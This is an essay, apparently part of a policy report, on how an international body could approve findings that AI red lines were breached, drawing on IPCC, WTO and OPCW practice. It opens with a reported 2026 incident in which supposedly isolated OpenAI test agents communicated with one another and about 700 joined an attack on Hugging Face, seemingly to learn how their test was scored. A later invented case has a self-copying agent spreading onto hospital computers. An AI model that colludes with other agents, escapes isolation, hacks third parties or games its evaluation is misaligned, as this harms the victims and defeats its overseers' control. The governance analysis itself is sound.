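The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows which parts of a breach finding are facts and which are judgments. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had likely carried it out. The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI published *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. According to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

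No government had to approve these reports, and neither is a breach finding. But an international body would have to make similar claims:

| Claim | Fact or judgment? |
|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face | Fact, which the victim's records can establish |
| OpenAI's agents did it | Fact, if the agents' records and the victim's records match |
| About 700 agents joined in | A count, but somebody had to decide what counts as joining in |
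| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Judgment about what their messages and reasoning mean |
| OpenAI must answer for what its agents did | Judgment about its duties and precautions |
| The attack crossed a red line | Judgment about the wording of the prohibition |

METR wrote only that the agents seemed primarily to want to understand the scoring, not to steal the answers. Even complete logs of what the agents wrote may not settle their motive, because an AI system's written reasoning does not always show what produced its behaviour. If a treaty prohibited only deliberate attacks, a government could accept every log and still dispute that a breach occurred.

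The wording of the prohibition would matter just as much. A ban on AI systems that break into computers without permission would plainly cover the incident, but states would argue longer over whether a ban on systems beyond human control covered it. The accused could say that OpenAI identified its agents and moved to contain them, and the accuser could reply that OpenAI did so nine days after the attack began.

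Negotiators could also change a finding's meaning without changing its confidence level, as IPCC delegations have often done. "OpenAI attacked Hugging Face", "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face" and "an attack occurred during an OpenAI test" could all carry "high confidence", but they imply very different degrees of blame for the company.

The incident is encouraging in one respect, because a company published evidence of its own systems' misconduct and an outside organisation examined it. But no treaty penalty depended on the outcome. A company that expected such a penalty might release its logs more slowly, and its lawyers would probably help decide what to release.

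States probably would bargain over an AI breach finding if its publication needed their consent. They would have stronger motives than IPCC delegations do, and fewer published studies to restrain them. Where good logs exist, they would argue more about who was responsible and what the prohibition meant than about whether the event happened. A powerful state might also avoid the negotiation by refusing to join the body, which seems plausible given the American statement about the UN panel.

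### What bargaining would do to "high confidence"

A calculation with invented numbers shows what readers would lose. Suppose experts investigate 200 alleged breaches, 100 real and 100 false alarms. They report "high confidence" in 80 of the real breaches and 10 of the false alarms. A reader who sees "high confidence" can be 89% sure of a breach, because 80 of those 90 findings are right. Where the experts report a lower level or none, the chance of a breach is 18%, or 20 in 110.

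States can distort this in two ways. The accused and their allies might use vetoes to strip the level from 60% of the "high" findings. Or accusers might get half of the lesser findings raised to "high":

| | "High" in 100 real breaches | "High" in 100 false alarms | Chance of a breach if "high" | Chance of a breach if not "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 80 | 10 | 89% | 18% |
| Vetoes strip 60% of "high" findings | 32 | 4 | 89% | 41% |
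| Accusers raise half of the rest | 90 | 55 | 62% | 18% |
| Both | 42 | 49 | 46% | 53% |

Vetoes make findings without the phrase "high confidence" misleading, because those findings now include many real breaches. Findings that carry the phrase are as reliable as before. A government that avoids it will say that the experts were unsure, and a reader who thinks the chance of a breach is 18% will be inclined to believe the government, although the true figure is 41%.

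Pressure from accusers has the opposite effect. A finding without "high confidence" is as reassuring as before, but a "high confidence" finding now indicates only a 62% chance of a real breach, and more than half of the falsely accused receive one. If both kinds of pressure operate, the "high confidence" level becomes almost useless, appearing slightly more often in false alarms than in real breaches.

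The result for vetoes assumes that they remove the same share of correct and mistaken findings. This is a fair guess if a state's power decides whether it can use a veto, since powerful states may be guilty or innocent. But innocent states may have better evidence to offer. If objections removed 90% of the mistaken "high" findings and 60% of the correct ones, 97% of the remaining "high" findings would be correct, and approval would help filter out errors, as a good review does. If guilty states fought harder, so that objections removed 80% of the correct findings and 40% of the mistaken ones, the share that were correct would fall to 73%.

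The results also depend on the share of allegations that are true. If only one in ten were real, "high confidence" would mean a 47% chance of a breach even without bargaining, and pressure from accusers would cut that to 15%. Vetoes would do less harm, raising the chance of a breach behind a lesser finding only from 2% to 7%. Accusers are therefore the greater threat to a body that receives many malicious complaints, while the accused are the greater threat to one that investigates only well-supported cases.

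The calculation also assumes that readers cannot tell a finding that lost its "high" level to a veto from one that never had it. If they could, they would know that 89% of the downgraded findings concerned real breaches, as before. The vetoes would then not mislead readers about the evidence, but they could still block a penalty that depended on the published level.

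## Choosing an approval procedure for AI breach findings

States that agree on AI red lines will also have to agree on who may change a breach finding, preferably before they know who will be accused. People drafting the approval procedure can learn from the IPCC, which asked outsiders to review its procedures in 2010 and then changed little about approval.

### What the 2010 review of the IPCC recommended

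The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that line-by-line approval drew more concerns and suggestions from questionnaire respondents than any other part of the process. Most respondents wanted governments to "buy in" to the findings, but many suspected political motives behind late changes. The reviewers were less worried, partly because governments with different aims might cancel each other out. Opposing demands would balance out if a plenary averaged them, but under consensus they can end in deletion, as in Brussels.

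The reviewers also noted that sessions commonly end with an all-night meeting, so people with stamina and countries with large delegations can have the most influence. They described two remedies. Governments could raise every issue before the plenary, or they could adopt the summary one section at a time and concentrate on its key messages. The reviewers thought adopting it by section would be faster and leave less opportunity for political interference, but they formally recommended only that governments send written comments before the plenary.

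In comments published by the IPCC (2010), one government called line-by-line approval essential and wanted more emphasis on the authors' ability to veto unscientific changes. Governments kept line-by-line approval. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary of the 33rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2011) records that in May 2011 the Panel clarified its existing practice on written comments and made consulting the chapters' lead authors part of the rules.

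In addition to its advice about the confidence scale, the InterAcademy Council made five other recommendations on uncertainty:

- All working groups should rate the evidence and agreement behind their findings.
- Authors should give a traceable account of their ratings.
- They should state probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and explain the basis for them.

- They should print numbers beside likelihood terms.
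- Where practical, they should use formal elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for their probabilities.

The IPCC adopted most of this quickly because its co-chairs had drafted new guidance before the review appeared. Thomas Stocker, a co-chair of Working Group I, told delegates that five of the six recommendations were already being addressed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010). The Panel endorsed the guidance in May 2011.

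The InterAcademy Council's review found that some statements in the 2007 impacts summary had received "high confidence" because they were too vague to refute. Negotiators could likewise secure "high confidence" for a breach finding by wording it vaguely.

### Who sets the level, and when it becomes public

The people who examined the evidence should normally set the confidence level, because they can explain it. A director who signs the finding could settle their disagreements faster, but governments would then need to pressure only one person.

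Formal elicitation suits a breach finding. Suppose five experts each write down in private how probable it is that a company switched off a safety control, and their answers are 60%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The body can publish the median, 85%, and the range. Readers then know that one expert was much less sure than the others, and a delegation can't change the figure unless an expert changes an answer. Publishing numbers also protects the accused, because an "unlikely" breach can sound more probable than it is. The InterAcademy Council cited research showing that people who see only words may overestimate low probabilities.

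Publishing the confidence level before states see the text would expose any later change, but it would also expose the experts' mistakes before the accused could point them out, and a false accusation can do damage even after it is corrected. One compromise is to deposit a dated copy of the finding with an outside archive and then give the accused three weeks to comment in private. The archive would release the original alongside the final version, so readers could see any changes. The accused might still leak the draft during those three weeks.

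### What states may change

States could have the right to change the claim, the level, both or neither:

| States may change | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Governments can correct anything | Any part of the finding can become a concession |
| Only the claim | The experts' level stays out of the bargaining | The claim becomes too vague for its level to matter |
| Only the level | Everyone knows exactly what the experts allege | The accused bargains directly over how guilty it looks |
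| Neither | The experts answer for every word | A mistake survives if the experts will not admit it |

A confidence level applies to one exact claim, so protecting only the level is not enough, even though delegations could then still improve unclear writing. After any change to the claim, the sentence should go back to the experts for a new level. This would take time, but it would also discourage delegations from proposing changes on the last night.

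States have a better case for deciding what the prohibition means, since they wrote it. The experts could rate their confidence about whether the event happened and who was responsible, and leave the legal question to the member states or a panel of lawyers. The chemical weapons team and the OPCW's member states divide the work similarly. States could still clear an ally by reading the prohibition narrowly, but they would have to do so openly, and the findings of fact would stand.

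### Whether the accused takes part

An accused government often has the best information about the case, and it is unfair to condemn it without hearing its side. It could participate fully in the meeting, reply only in writing, or recuse itself.

An accused party can participate fully with little harm if it cannot block the finding. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between its members, both sides may participate fully in the meeting that considers a report on their dispute, but the losing side alone cannot stop the report's adoption. If adoption required consensus, the same right to participate would give the losing side a veto.

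A written reply from the accused is usually enough for a breach finding. It forces the accused to commit to an account that the experts can check, and the experts should have to publish a response. If the accused is a company, it should reply separately from its home government, because the two may have different things to hide. If the accused has to abstain when states vote, its accuser should too. This makes the vote fairer but not neutral, because their allies can still vote.

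The experts may also have ties to the accused. The InterAcademy Council pointed out that IPCC authors may have to contradict their own government's representatives while sitting beside them, which is most awkward for authors who work for that government. Under a policy the IPCC adopted in 2011, people who help write a report should avoid approving it on behalf of a government. But according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates dropped a proposed requirement to disclose membership of government delegations after some objected that many countries have few experts. AI expertise is scarce too, so a strict ban on such ties might leave a breach investigation without anyone who understands the system.

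### Consensus, a majority or the WTO's rule

The choice of voting rule determines how many friends an accused state needs. If 40 states all vote, these are the numbers:

| Rule | Objectors needed to stop a finding | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | The accused |
| Two-thirds majority | 14 | An accused state with many allies |
| Simple majority | 20 | The side with more allies |
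| WTO rule | 40 | The experts |

Members of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body normally decide by consensus, but they adopt dispute panels' reports by "negative consensus", which METI, Japan's trade ministry, explains means that they adopt a report unless every member present objects. The government that won the dispute has no reason to object, so the loser cannot block the report even if every member except the winner objects. Members have at least 20 days to read the report, and those that object must give written reasons at least 10 days before members meet to consider it. If nobody appeals, members adopt the report within 60 days of its circulation.

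For an AI breach finding, the victim's government would usually be in the winner's position. The rule would prevent an accused state from withholding approval to get the wording changed, and the report would still have the standing of a decision by the member states. But a mistaken report would be just as hard to stop as a correct one, so the accused would need somewhere to appeal.

Appeals turned out to be the weak point of the WTO's system. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until, on 11 December 2019, it had fewer than the three members needed to decide a case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent the report from being adopted by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping appeal judges in office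 until their successors are appointed, or by letting an appeal lapse if nobody hears it within a fixed time.

A majority vote suits penalties better. Governments have to carry out penalties and can reasonably disagree about whether a fine or a suspension would help. A vote separate from the one on the findings would let a state oppose the penalty without pretending to doubt the evidence.

### Printing dissents

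Printing dissents, as American intelligence estimates do, lets a government record its objection instead of blocking the text. A dissent should state the confidence level the government would have chosen and the evidence for it, not just that its scientists disagree. The body should also limit the length of dissents and combine identical ones. Otherwise, 15 allied governments could obscure a one-page finding with 15 copies of the same objection.

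Naming dissenters helps readers allow for their interests, but it also discourages dissent. De Pryck writes that delegates are reluctant to be named in an IPCC summary and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead. Naming would deter governments that object only to cause delay, but it might also silence a small state that has an honest doubt and depends on the accuser for trade. That risk seems acceptable for governments, which can defend themselves better than individuals can. An expert who lives under the accused government may need her reasons printed without her name.

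### What happens if nobody agrees

What each side will accept depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose a "high confidence" finding would do $10 billion of damage to an accused government, a "medium confidence" finding $6 billion, and a finding with no confidence level $3 billion. If the level is deleted when talks fail, the government is better off refusing both "high" and "medium". If the experts' version is published with "high confidence" when talks fail, the government gains nothing by refusing, so it has to find evidence that will persuade the experts.

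If disagreement means no report at all, whoever needs the report less has the advantage. This is usually the accused, but not always. According to De Pryck, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the IPCC's 2014 Synthesis Report. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign. The delegates agreed on the paragraph the next day. The authors had no vote, but their threat made failing to agree worse for the governments.

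For breach findings, the best default is to publish the experts' version. The main argument against this is that experts who know their text will appear anyway may stop listening to objections. Requiring them to answer every substantive objection in writing reduces that risk, and allowing an appeal reduces it further. The body should also set a publication date, because indefinite delay would have the same effect as a veto.

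### Would states ignore findings they had not approved?

The main objection to these limits is that governments may ignore findings they did not help to approve. De Pryck quotes Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the IPCC's Bureau, who credit approval sessions with creating "broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge". A body that polices AI red lines would need at least as much support from governments, because its findings, however accurate, would protect people only if governments enforced them.

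Governments can have ownership of the mandate and method instead of the wording. De Pryck notes that this ownership already begins when governments approve the outline of an IPCC report. For AI red lines, they could agree in advance on the prohibited acts, the standard of proof, the selection of experts, the confidence scale and the penalty at each level. A government that had accepted all of this would find it harder to reject a finding just because it disliked the result.

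Experience with chemical weapons supports this reply. OPCW members suspended Syria's rights on the basis of findings that none of them had edited. Approval of the wording, on the other hand, does not guarantee action. Greenhouse gas emissions have risen steadily since the climate regime began in 1992, as Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, point out. (Emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC's approved summaries, so this doesn't show that approval is useless.)

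But a government can turn against a system even when it helped write the mandate. The United States played a central role in designing the WTO's system for settling disputes, and later disabled its Appellate Body. The US trade representative's office accused the body of chronically violating the rules that members had set, including a 90-day deadline for its reports. A government that loses can therefore also complain that the experts exceeded the agreed mandate. The complaint may be justified, and a drafter can make it rarer by setting deadlines that experts can meet and defining the prohibited acts narrowly.

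Andresen and colleagues compared six environmental regimes and concluded that the design of a scientific committee matters but is seldom decisive. Scientific advice has less influence when political conflict is intense, so a powerful state may reject a serious breach finding under any procedure. Letting governments approve the wording might win that state's acceptance, but only by removing what it objects to. Letting governments own the mandate is more likely to keep the support of the other states, which would have to impose the penalty.

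### One finding under three procedures

An invented case shows what each choice costs. A treaty prohibits the release of AI agents that copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission. An agent made by Velmor, a company in Arland, copies itself onto hospital computers in Belmark. Five experts draft this finding:

> Velmor's agent copied itself onto computers at 14 hospitals without permission (very high confidence). Velmor staff had switched off the control that would have prevented this (high confidence).

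The draft wrongly counts two hospitals that had agreed to test the agent. The correct number is 12, and only Arland's government has the contracts that prove the two agreed. The evidence about the control is a former employee's account and a six-hour gap in Velmor's logs. Four experts have high confidence in it and one has medium confidence. Suppose that Velmor's staff did switch the control off.

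**Line-by-line consensus.** Forty governments send written comments for eight weeks and then meet for a week. Arland produces the contracts, and the experts correct the number. Arland then refuses to accept any mention of Velmor, while Belmark refuses to lower "high confidence" to "medium". On the last night they agree on this:

> An AI agent copied itself onto computers at 12 hospitals without permission (very high confidence). A control that would have prevented this was not operating.

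Every government, including Arland's, has now accepted that the copying took place. But the finding no longer includes who made the agent or why the control was off, so Belmark cannot use it to seek a penalty.

**Expert report followed by a vote.** Arland has three weeks to reply in writing. It sends the contracts because the lower number helps it, and the experts publish their report in the fifth week:

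> Velmor's agent copied itself onto computers at 12 hospitals without permission (very high confidence). Velmor staff had switched off the control that would have prevented this (high confidence).

In the ninth week, governments vote 28 to 7 for a fine, with five abstentions. Arland calls the experts biased and says it will not cooperate next time. If it had refused to reply, the report would still say 14. Readers do not learn that one expert had only medium confidence about the control.

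**Director's estimate with printed dissents.** The head of the treaty body's staff takes the draft to technical institutes in six countries, including Arland. Arland's institute supplies the contracts, and the director publishes this in the fourth week:

> Velmor's agent copied itself onto computers at 12 hospitals without permission (very high confidence). Velmor staff had switched off the control that would have prevented this (high confidence). Arland's institute and one expert dissent on the second finding. The institute has low confidence in it because a power failure could also explain the gap in the logs. The expert has medium confidence in it because only one witness described what the staff did.

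Readers learn the most about the evidence from this version. But no government has agreed to it, and Arland's ministers will quote their own institute's dissent as though it were the finding. The confidence level in the main text also depends on a director whom powerful states may be able to replace.

| | Consensus | Expert report and vote | Director's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to publication | 9 weeks | 5 weeks, with a vote in the ninth | 4 weeks |
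| Number of hospitals | Correct | Correct if Arland replies | Correct if Arland's institute helps |
| Who switched off the control | Missing | Stated | Stated, with two dissents |
| Governments that accept it | 40 | 28 voted to act on it | None formally |

The times are invented, and a real investigation would add months to each. Consensus took longest here and would take even longer if governments could not agree on a date to meet. Consensus would be sensible if Belmark mainly needed Arland's help to clean its hospitals' computers, since the agreed text is enough for that. If states want to decide on a penalty, the expert report and vote is better, provided the dissents are printed as in the director's estimate. Printing them would take almost no extra time, and governments would vote knowing that the evidence about the control rested heavily on one witness.

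### Warning signs

Someone who has to judge a procedure, or a finding that came out of one, should be suspicious if:

- Governments see the proposed level before anyone outside has a dated copy of it.
- A level changes and no expert explains why in writing.
- A claim becomes vaguer while its level stays the same or rises.
- The name of the accused disappears between the draft and the published text.
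- An objector offers neither evidence nor a level of its own.
- Disagreement leads to deletion, or delays publication with no final date.
- The deciding vote comes after small delegations have left. Long hours at a 2025 IPCC session had this effect, according to IISD's *IPCC Agrees Working Group Report Outlines, No Decision on Delivery Timeline*.
- The experts' mandate, budget or appointments come up for renewal while a case is pending, and the accused can block them.
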